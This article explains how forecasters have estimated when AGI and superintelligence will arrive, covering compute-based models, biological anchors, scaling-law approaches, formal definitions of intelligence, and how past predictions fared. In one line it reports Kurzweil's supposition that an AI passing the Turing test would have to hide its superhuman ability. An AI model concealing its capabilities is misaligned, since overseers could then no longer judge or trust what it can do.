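# Models of machine intelligence as forecasts of superintelligence: what they measure and how well they have predicted

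## What a forecast based on a model of intelligence consists of

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intelligence that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. For more than sixty years, statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have guessed when it might arrive. Many of these forecasts rest on judgement alone, with someone who knows the field weighing the arguments and naming a year. Others rest on a model of intelligence. The forecaster chooses a quantity that should track how capable a machine is, such as the computing power behind it or its score on a set of tests, decides what value would mark the start of superintelligence, and estimates how long machines will take to reach it.

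A forecast based on a model is easier for other people to check than a hunch. Anyone who derives a date such as 2035 from a model has to show the data, the threshold to be reached and the assumed rate of progress, and a critic who accepts two of these can still reject the third. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an elaborate model of this kind, defends modelling on much the same grounds. It also acknowledges that only some of its parameters rest on data and that the others are "intuitive guesses", so the forecast still depends on judgement, but readers can see where that judgement was used.

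### Superintelligence and AGI

In the classic early account, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected the first such machine to design better ones, in what he called an intelligence explosion. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's similar 2014 definition of superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain that matters.

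Both definitions require high ability across many tasks, so a program that beats every human at Go and can do nothing else qualifies under neither. Neither definition specifies how far above humans a superintelligence must be. The AI Futures Project has tried to quantify this by requiring that, on virtually every cognitive task, a superintelligence be twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. On an imaginary scale where the median professional scores 100 and the best human 140, superintelligence would begin at 220. This threshold is precise only if the scale has units in which one gap can be twice another, and many scales don't. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a stricter standard, requiring a superintelligence to outperform large organisations of human experts.

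Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the lower milestone, is a system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which human and which tasks to use for the comparison. Genewein and colleagues use the median human, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, while others require it only on most. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted by the AI evaluation organisation METR, requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

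These differences move dates by decades, so a date for "AGI" is close to useless without a definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, the median date was 2116. The time needed for adoption may account for some of the 69-year gap, but the report also interprets the gap as an effect of how the survey worded its questions.

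AGI and superintelligence need separate thresholds because nobody knows how long it would take to get from one to the other. Müller and Bostrom asked about the two separately when they polled 170 experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2040 a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. If such a machine existed, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that one greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years, and a 75 per cent chance that it would follow within thirty. These answers are consistent with superintelligence arriving in the early 2040s or around 2070.

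Uneven ability is another reason to keep the thresholds for AGI and superintelligence separate. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because present models already are, though they lack generality. A system can therefore have a very high average score and still miss both thresholds because it does some things badly. To count as AGI, it must do most of those things as well as an ordinary person, and to count as superintelligent, it must do nearly all of them better than the best people.

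### Scale, threshold and trend rule

Every forecast of this type has three parts. The scale is the quantity that stands for machine intelligence. The threshold is the point on the scale that counts as the milestone. The trend rule is the assumption about how fast systems move along the scale. In the simplest case they gain the same number of points every year, and the forecast is a single line of arithmetic:

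*date = now + (threshold − present score) / yearly gain*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best system scores 150 today and that the best score rises by 15 points a year. Superintelligence is then two years away if it begins at 180, and four years away if it begins at 210. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every measurement and about the pace of progress, but one would expect to wait twice as long because they chose a higher threshold for superintelligence.

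Changing the trend rule can matter even more. Keep the invented scores, and let the yearly gain itself grow or shrink:

| Trend rule (invented) | Years until 180 | Years until 210 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points every year | 2 | 4 |
| Gain doubles each year (15, 30, 60 …) | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Gain halves each year (15, 7.5, 3.75 …) | approaches 180, never arrives | never |

If progress accelerates, the disagreement over the threshold changes the forecast date by nine months instead of two years. If progress slows, the disagreement hardly matters either, because all the remaining gains add up to 30 points. So people who expect AI to speed up its own development have less reason to care exactly where superintelligence begins, and people who expect a plateau may consider the whole calculation irrelevant. All three rules predict the same 15-point gain in the first year, so a year of data would not distinguish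 them.

Many of the quantities that forecasters use grow exponentially, which means they are multiplied by the same factor in each equal period. The doubling time is how long such a quantity takes to double. The standard example is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running an AI system, though the word can also mean the chips and data centres that do the work. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, a doubling time of six months. Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms, which get more out of each operation, as if they were extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues put its growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling time of roughly three and a half months.

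For exponential growth the forecaster divides logarithms instead of points:

*date = now + log(threshold / present level) / log(yearly growth factor)*

A calculation by the AI Futures Project applies the formula with one of its three parts missing. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, their annual revenue would grow 5,000-fold to $100 trillion in six years, by the end of 2031. The scale is clear and the trend is on record, but nobody knows what level of revenue would amount to AGI. Partly for that reason, and partly because revenue trends change so often, the AI Futures Project gives the result some weight but prefers to extrapolate capabilities directly.

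Their own model has the same basic structure but is more complex. Its scale is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. The first threshold is the horizon at which AI could replace a software project's entire coding staff. The trend rule starts as exponential growth, which the forecasters then adjust to allow for slower growth if money and chips run short and faster growth if AI speeds up AI research.

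### Tests for machines and tests for people

Most scales other than compute come from tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare AI systems. The systems tested now are mostly large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. These programs learn from huge quantities of text and can then write, translate, summarise and answer questions.

Benchmarks have two well-known faults. If the questions have leaked into the text a model trained on, its score will be too high, a problem that Bengio and colleagues list as data contamination. Scores also stop rising once systems answer nearly every question correctly, even if the systems keep improving. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. This makes it difficult to extrapolate benchmark scores over ten or twenty years.

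An IQ test first yields a raw score, such as the number of items a person got right. Testers find where that score ranks among those of a large sample of people, then convert the rank into a position on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. An IQ of 130 means that a person scored higher than roughly 98 per cent of people, not that they are 30 per cent more intelligent than average. The method also doesn't guarantee that the step from 100 to 115 covers as much ability as the step from 130 to 145. Because IQ is based on rank among people, it can't measure how far a machine surpasses all of them.

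The general factor, or *g*, goes back to 1904, when the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in seemingly unrelated ones. He inferred that a general mental ability lay behind them all. In statistical terms, *g* is what people's scores on different mental tests have in common. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from the correlations between tests. It describes how people differ from one another, and whether AI systems differ in a similar way has to be tested using their own scores.

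### How such a forecast can fail, and how to score it

The quantity may not track intelligence. Compute is an input, and as Sarma and colleagues point out, the level of input does not determine how capable the resulting system is. Test scores measure intelligence more directly, but a score that is a good guide over the range where people have checked it can be a poor one beyond that range. Müller and Bostrom were unsure whether "more" and "less" intelligent can be compared along a single dimension. Any threshold for superintelligence lies above human level, and Genewein and colleagues say nobody has solved the problem of measuring general intelligence in that range with a finite benchmark.

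Forecasters have to argue for the threshold or guess it, because no superintelligence exists to calibrate it against. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its choice of time horizon for full coding automation is a guess. Thresholds based on human ability are also unstable, because they rise as better tools and education let people do more.

Whether the trend held is the part of the forecast that later data can settle, but it is easy to read too much into a good result. If the system in the invented example reaches 180 exactly two years from now but is nothing like superintelligent, the forecast was wrong even though the trend rule was right, because either the threshold or the scale was flawed.

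So far, the only forecasts of superintelligence that we can check are those whose dates have passed, including two by Good. Before 1965, in a passage that Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes, he guessed a date of 1978 and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century. The first forecast was wrong. The second counts against him less because he allowed that it might not happen.

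However, a record made up only of expired dates favors forecasts of a distant year. As long as no superintelligence exists, every forecast whose date has passed was too early, and a forecast that will turn out decades too late looks no worse today than one that is exactly right.

That leaves the intermediate predictions, meaning what a model implied about the years before the milestone, such as how much compute a training run would use by a given date, what a benchmark score would be, or how long a task AI could finish. Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks a stock of resolved AGI forecasts for testing calibration, which is whether, across many events given a 70 per cent chance, for example, about 70 per cent happen. They recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones to help fill the gap, but warn that good calibration on short-range questions does not guarantee accuracy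 about an unprecedented event.

In the invented example, the constant-gain rule implies a score of 165 a year from now. If the score is 158 instead, the yearly gain is 8 points, and at that rate reaching 180 would take another two years and nine months rather than the one year forecast. If the score is 165, the rule has passed a test, but the result does not narrow the disagreement between forecasters about 180 and 210.

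## Intelligence measured as computing power

For about fifty years, some forecasters have measured machine intelligence by computing power. They start from the human brain, the only thing known to produce human-level intelligence, and estimate how many operations it performs each second. A computer that performs as many should have the raw capacity to do what a brain does, and they use the long record of falling computer prices to estimate when such a machine will be affordable. Since 2020, forecasters have mostly counted the total operations needed to train an AI system, which measures how much work went into teaching it rather than how powerful the machine is.

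### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist later based at Carnegie Mellon University, came to the idea in the early 1970s because his computer vision programs worked so poorly. Even simple stereo vision was hopelessly slow on the mainframe he used, and he concluded that the machine had far too little computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that this view was unorthodox. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were powerful enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs.

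Moravec first estimated the brain's computing power by comparing its switching operations with those in computer circuits. He arrived at about a trillion (10¹²) operations a second, a million times what AI researchers' machines could do. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he thought the gap could close in ten years and that human equivalence might follow "perhaps by the next decade". He later said he had in mind an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which nobody funded.

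Moravec found a better argument for his 1988 book *Mind Children* and revised it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Scientists understand fairly well what the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does. It detects edges and motion, as robot vision programs do, so Moravec could work out how much computing it takes to match a known piece of nerve tissue.

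The retina makes about a million detections at a time, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each one. So matching the retina takes:

*1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions a second*

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If nerve tissue does the same amount of computing per cubic centimetre everywhere, matching the whole brain takes:

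*10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions a second*

The 1988 version used the same figure for the retina but scaled it up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. Moravec switched to scaling by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. This raised the estimate tenfold without any new measurement of what the brain does.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second at chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two evenly matched, as they nearly were. But nobody has measured that fraction, and a third would also have seemed plausible if Deep Blue had needed ten times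 the hardware.

Moravec's last step was to plot the computing power that $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines built since 1900. The doubling time had shrunk from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. He focused on cheap machines because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. From this trend, he expected home computers to reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second before 2030.

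Moravec used the history of his own field to argue that a machine's ability depends on its computing power. A robot that ran a million instructions per second could follow a white line, and one that ran 100 million could follow a road. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but AI researchers bought ever cheaper machines, so the power they worked with stayed at roughly a million instructions per second. He thought this explained the field's disappointing results over those thirty years.

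His dates for capability were later than his dates for hardware. In *The Universal Robot* (1991) he expected household robots with the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, robots that learn like small mammals by 2020, robots about as smart as monkeys by 2030 and robots that reason by 2040. He did not expect robots to replace people in every essential task until after 2050. In *Rise of the Robots* he again gave 2050 as the date by which machines would start to rival human intelligence.

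### Bostrom's two bounds and Kurzweil's curve

Bostrom, whose definition of superintelligence appears in the opening section, turned Moravec's argument into a forecast of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He took 10¹⁴ operations a second as the lower bound for a human-level machine. For the upper bound he assumed that a computer would have to reproduce every signal between neurons:

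*10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 connections each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations a second*

The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to another ten years for access to machines that powerful.

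Bostrom's case depended on software as well as hardware. He thought neuroscientists might work out the brain's learning rules and initial wiring by about 2012, and called this "a wild guess". He argued that superintelligence would come soon after human-level AI, because the machines would help design their successors and copy skills from one another. The abstract presents a case for superhuman AI in the first third of this century. In 2008 Bostrom added that he had meant only that such a case existed, and that he gave less than a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2033.

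The inventor Ray Kurzweil used higher figures for the brain and a steeper trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that reproducing what each brain region does would take 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Simulating the details of every neuron and connection would take 10¹⁹. He also thought that the doubling time itself was shrinking, and fitted this curve to a century of data:

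*calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)*

Kurzweil's formula has the year in an exponent inside another exponent, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. It predicts that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023 and 10²⁶, his estimate for all human brains combined, in 2049.

Kurzweil is better known for two other dates, both of which he kept in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He expects that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, which means conversing by text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. He expects the Singularity, when people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence millions of times, around 2045. The 2029 date is for roughly human-level AI, though Kurzweil points out that a machine able to pass the test would by then be well beyond the best humans in most fields and would have to hide this to pass.

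### What happened to the hardware, and what happened to the machines

Bostrom's hardware dates were good. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and supercomputers passed 10¹⁷ in about 2018. Moravec's forecast for home computers also looks sound. Graphics cards costing between $1,000 and $2,000 reached about 10¹⁴ operations a second in the early 2020s, but only on arithmetic they can do in parallel, whereas Moravec counted general-purpose instructions.

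Kurzweil's curve was too steep, because growth in computing power stayed exponential but did not speed up as his theory required. In 1999 he predicted that an ordinary computer would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), an unfriendly blog post, compares this with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and performed about 10¹³ calculations a second, less than a thousandth of the predicted speed. Kurzweil's own later figures also show slower growth than he predicted. His formula implies that the computing power a dollar buys grew about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. In the 2024 book he puts the growth since 2005 at 11,200-fold, roughly a twentieth of that. He also gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, up from the one year he gave in 2005.

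The capability forecasts did worse than the hardware forecasts. When Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure for the brain, Bostrom noted in a postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, until 2017. A defender could reply that AI researchers didn't have Blue Gene/L, and that Bostrom had allowed them ten more years to get comparable machines. The deep learning boom did begin within those ten years. Still, nobody could have predicted from hardware trends which design would work, or that it would learn from text.

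Moravec predicted that by 2010 households would have general-purpose robots that could clean the bathroom and cook dinner, but they did not. He also expected successive generations of robots to master perception and movement first and to add human-level reasoning near the end. Language models learned to write, program and reason without bodies, while robots lagged behind. Forecasters can't tell from a single figure for the brain's computing power which abilities machines will gain first.

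Kurzweil has attached dates to enough predictions for others to grade them. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the years 2009 and 2019 in detail. Nine volunteers assessed 172 of its statements about 2009 in random order, counting a statement as true if it held by 2011. Of their 531 verdicts, 27 per cent were "true" and 15 per cent "weakly true", a hit rate of 42 per cent. Another 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false", and the volunteers could not classify the rest. A second, less controlled group of volunteers judged 57 per cent to be failures. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct in one review and 127 of 147 in another.

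His predictions for 2019 did much worse. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 statements, and Slashdot reported their verdicts as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. Many of the misses were about virtual reality, such as the claim that a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch would be widely available.

These hit rates cover predictions about everything from phone calls to classrooms, so they are weak evidence about Kurzweil's dates for machine intelligence. They are also hard to interpret without knowing how obvious each prediction looked in 1999. The drop from 42 to 24 per cent is more informative, because both sets of predictions came from the same book and errors had ten more years to grow in the later set. Some readers suspect that most of his predictions will come true later than he said, which a regrading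 in 2029 or 2039 could test.

### What a brain's worth of hardware leaves out

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously:

| Estimate | Operations a second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | 10¹² | Switching operations in the brain |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled up by volume |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | Reproducing the function of each brain region |
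| Bostrom, 1998 (upper bound) | 10¹⁷ | Every signal between neurons |
| Kurzweil, 2005 (detailed) | 10¹⁹ | Details of every neuron and connection |

The highest estimate is ten million times the lowest, a gap equal to 23 years of progress if the doubling time is one year, or 35 years if it is 18 months. Better neuroscience would not fully close the gap, because the estimates are partly of different things. The low ones assume that a programmer can find a shortcut to the same results as a block of tissue, while the high ones assume that the computer has to copy the tissue. Which assumption is right depends on how good the software is, and we can't learn that by counting neurons.

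Bostrom favoured the low end. He argued that evolution has had a very long time to perfect edge detection, so the retina is probably more efficient than the parts of the brain that do higher thinking. If so, an estimate based on the retina is too high for the rest of the brain. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that we already know what those other parts compute.

All three authors knew that hardware was not enough. Kurzweil called it "necessary but not sufficient", and in an interview for Edge's *The Singularity* he conceded that the software was the more controversial part. He expected researchers to get the software by studying the brain, since the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of his argument, points out that he shows knowledge of the brain is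 growing fast but never estimates how many years the software will take. His argument therefore doesn't show that the software will arrive along with the hardware.

Most of the software came from training large networks on large amounts of data, with little help from brain scans. A computer as powerful as a brain can do nothing useful with an untrained network, so a forecaster also needs to know how much computing the training will take. Moravec partly anticipated this in 1998. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, then copy the results into every machine. But his forecast dates covered only the computers inside the robots.

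### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made training the centre of her 2020 report on what she called biological anchors. Her milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and later writers have usually read her dates as dates for AGI. She asked how many operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, when the most advanced model, GPT-3, had needed about 10²³. Each of her anchors uses a fact about biology to suggest an answer:

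| Anchor | What it assumes training must match | Rough total of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Everything one brain computes while growing up | 10²⁴ |
| Neural network, short tasks | A brain-sized network learning from tasks that last seconds | 10³² |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same brain-sized network, tasks of hours or days | 10³⁵ |
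| Neural network, long tasks | The same brain-sized network, tasks of months or years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | Everything all animal nervous systems have ever computed | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime anchor multiplies a brain's operations per second by the number of seconds it has been running. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 10²⁴ in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The evolution anchor adds up the operations of every animal's nervous system. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* explains that this count runs from the first creatures with neurons to modern humans. Worms account for most of the total, despite their tiny nervous systems.

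For the neural network anchors, Cotra imagined a network that does about as much computing per second as a brain. Larger networks need more training examples, and machine learning research gives a rough idea of how many more. The computing needed for each example depends on how long the network must run before its performance can be measured. If a task lasts a thousand times longer, the total computing also rises a thousandfold. Nobody knew which task length was right, so Cotra used three.

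She then averaged the anchors, giving much of the weight to the neural network versions, and estimated when someone could afford a training run of that size. The estimate depended on the price of computing, how much companies would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the number of operations needed. The resulting median date was in the early 2050s. Two years later she moved her own median to 2040.

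The figure for algorithms had the weakest support, and Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component. She relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown of image-recognition programs. The best program of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than the best of 2012 to reach the same accuracy, so the number of operations needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress would be slower on a broad goal than on a narrow, well-defined test, so she chose a lower rate.

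### A scaling law in place of the brain

In 2023 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, published the "direct approach", a model based on a scaling law rather than on the brain. A scaling law is an empirical formula for how a language model's errors in predicting the next word shrink as training compute grows. The errors never fall to zero, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The gap between the errors and their minimum shows how much the language model's writing still differs from a person's. The smaller the gap, the more words an ideal judge would have to read to tell the two apart.

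Epoch AI set a threshold by estimating the amount of compute at which a judge could not tell whether a scientist or a model had written a text of a given length, such as that of a scientific paper. A model that good should be able to do whatever part of the scientist's job consists of writing. The estimate is closer to an upper bound than a best guess, since a model could be very useful long before it could imitate a scientist that well. Epoch AI's median date was within a few decades of Cotra's.

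This threshold has one advantage over Cotra's because it comes from measurements of language models and needs no guesses about neurons. However, the forecaster has to extend the scaling law far beyond the largest models that existed when Epoch AI made the estimate, and assume that ability will keep increasing as models make fewer errors in predicting words. The method also cannot forecast ability beyond human level, because a perfect imitation of human writing is only as good as the humans it imitates.

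### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejected the method in 2021. He argued that the computing used by a brain or by evolution is a very poor guide to what a machine of a different design would need, and he expected the design to change. Inventors could build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900, whatever they spent, and a steady trend in the cost of engines would not have captured the difference. If current methods would take until the 2050s to produce AGI, researchers would have thirty years to find better ones. He therefore expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, though he offered no model of his own for when it would arrive.

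Yudkowsky presented Moravec as a cautionary example of someone who had used the same method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Several readers objected that he had misread Moravec. In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to catch up by 2030. He thought machines that surpass people in every important way were about fifty years away. On that reading, his capability forecast has not yet failed, and the supercomputer part of his hardware forecast was right.

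The blogger Scott Alexander replied more fully in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He finds that the kind of design change Yudkowsky described has not happened so far. Progress since 2020 has come mostly from larger data centres and steady improvements to existing methods, as Cotra assumed. The one visible break in trend came around 2024, when companies began letting models do much more computing while answering a question. Alexander thinks this was too small to explain her error. But he gives Yudkowsky credit for the structure of his argument, which was that AGI could come early either because current methods worked quickly or because someone found better ones. A forecast that allowed for only one of these routes was therefore likely to be late.

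This does not refute Yudkowsky's first point. The scaling trends that held up describe machines, and Cotra could have used them without mentioning brains. She used the brain only to set the threshold for transformative AI, which nobody can check until such AI arrives. GPT-3 was within a factor of ten of her lowest threshold, the lifetime anchor. Training runs passed it soon afterwards without producing transformative models, though Cotra had given that anchor little weight.

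### Where the biological anchors forecast went wrong

The inputs are easier to check. In 2025 John Crox compared Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 with the assumptions in Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, and most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's model. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, had grown about 10.7-fold a year. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Their assumptions about spending and the price of computing were close, but they did not account for companies training each model for longer. Their main error was about algorithms, which they assumed would improve by about 30 per cent a year, while the data showed about 200 per cent.

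We can see how much this matters by using the formula for exponential growth from the opening section. Going from GPT-3's 10²³ operations to the 10³⁵ of the medium-task anchor means growing by a factor of 10¹²:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (as expected) | 21.6 | about 2042 |
| 8.3-fold (only the algorithm figure corrected) | 13.1 | about 2033 |
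| 10.7-fold (everything corrected) | 11.7 | about 2032 |

Correcting the algorithm figure alone removes more than eight of the ten years. (Cotra's full model gives later dates than this sketch because it doesn't let spending grow at the same rate forever.) The choice of anchor matters much less, because at 10.7-fold annual growth, a threshold a thousand times higher adds only about three years. Even the evolution anchor, which many critics had mocked, would be in reach by about 2037 if growth could continue that long.

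Most of Cotra's error came from her source, and her caution added to it. The image recognition study implied that algorithms were improving by about 70 per cent a year, and she lowered this to 30 per cent because she thought a broad goal would be harder. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of progress varies about tenfold with the task. Progress is fast at the frontier and slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, whereas Cotra had expected it to be slower on harder tasks.

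The blogger Nostalgebraist came close to spotting this in advance. He said that such a complicated model might depend on only one or two numbers, and mentioned the algorithm figure as a weak one. His other criticism, that Cotra's long report added little to Moore's law, the old rule that chips keep getting denser and cheaper, turned out not to be the problem. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that Cotra had treated several key rates as fixed numbers when they should have been ranges, which made the forecast overconfident. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now consider likely.

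When Crox reran Davidson's version with the measured growth rates, it gave AGI in 2030. Alexander takes this as a good sign for the method, because the date matches what people in the field now expect. This is limited support, because AGI had not arrived when he wrote and the rerun could be compared only with current opinion, which rests partly on the same growth rates. In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues find that compute-based models now centre on the 2030s, but they also list the lack of independent validation among the field's main weaknesses. So far, compute and spending have grown roughly as Cotra expected and algorithms have improved much faster than she expected, but the threshold remains untested.

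People also disagree about whether Cotra should have published a date at all. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, grants that the exercise has some value in private for people who know its limits, but calls it a mistake to publish an estimate with so many caveats. People did repeat the 2050s date without the caveats. But Crox could find the faulty number only because Cotra had written down each input and admitted which one she had researched least.

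### From human-level compute to superintelligence

Even a perfect estimate of the computing power needed for human-level AI would not give the threshold for superintelligence. Bostrom tried to get from one to the other through faster hardware. If a human-level AI moves to hardware twice as fast, it thinks twice as fast, and after a few more doublings it becomes what he calls a "weak superintelligence", a mind with ordinary human abilities that works much faster. This is the most solid part of his argument because it requires no new ideas. But a fast mind of ordinary ability may never have the insight of the best mathematician, so it would not clearly meet his definition of superintelligence.

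Kurzweil was the only one of these forecasters to put a number on a point far beyond human level. As AI Impacts reconstructs his argument, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s. With a trillion dollars a year spent on computers, each year's new machines would then match the combined computing power of all human brains, 10²⁶ calculations a second. He thought this would not transform human capability enough to count as the Singularity, so he set that point at a billion times as much computing power. His curve reaches that level in the mid-2040s, hence his date of 2045.

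AI Impacts finds no reason for the factor of a billion. If new machines equal to all human brains on Earth combined would not disrupt society in the early 2030s, it is unclear why machines a billion times as powerful would do so in the 2040s. Using the lower threshold puts the Singularity more than ten years earlier with the same hardware forecast.

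## Formal definitions: success across environments and efficiency at learning

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposes a mathematical definition of intelligence based on a system's performance rather than its computing power. They intended it to apply equally to a person, a chess program or something nobody has built yet. Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind three years later, is also known for one of the field's longest-standing forecasts, AGI around 2028, so his work is a good place to look for a link between a formal definition and a forecast date.

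In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a rival definition based on how efficiently a system learns. Unlike Legg and Hutter's, it led to a series of tests, called ARC-AGI, that AI companies now routinely run on their models.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter reduced many informal definitions to one idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their setup an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns something to observe and a number, the reward. A game of chess fits this pattern, with a reward for winning, and so does a day at work. An agent's intelligence is the sum of its rewards across all environments that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones:

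*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E*

Here π is the agent, defined as the complete rule for picking its next action from everything it has observed so far. E is the set of all environments that a program could produce, and μ is one of them. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit and keeps the infinite sum finite. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

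Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three environments exist, all of them games with two buttons. In the first game the left button always pays, and the shortest program for it is 1 bit long. In the second the paying button alternates, which takes 2 bits. In the third it follows a hidden pattern, which takes 3 bits. The weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that always presses left collects every reward in the first game and half the rewards in the other two:

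*1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/8 × 0.5 = 0.69*

An agent that plays the hidden-pattern game perfectly and guesses in the others scores 0.50. A third agent needs a few rounds to work out each game, so it collects 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 of the rewards. It plays no game perfectly but has the highest score of the three, 0.78.

An environment whose program is 20 bits longer than another's gets about a millionth of the weight. A program that simulated a hospital or a physics laboratory would be extremely long, so tasks like these would normally contribute almost nothing to the total. But a superintelligence would differ from an ordinary person mainly on hard tasks, so its lead might show up only many decimal places into the score.

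### Four objections

Nobody can compute the measure. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would have to check every shorter program, and some of those run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

The score also depends on the programming language used to write the environments, which theorists call the reference machine. An interpreter lets any general-purpose language run programs written in any other, so switching languages changes K by at most the interpreter's length. Genewein and colleagues note that this difference is often treated as irrelevant in the limit but may matter in practice. Because K is in an exponent, a 100-bit interpreter can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

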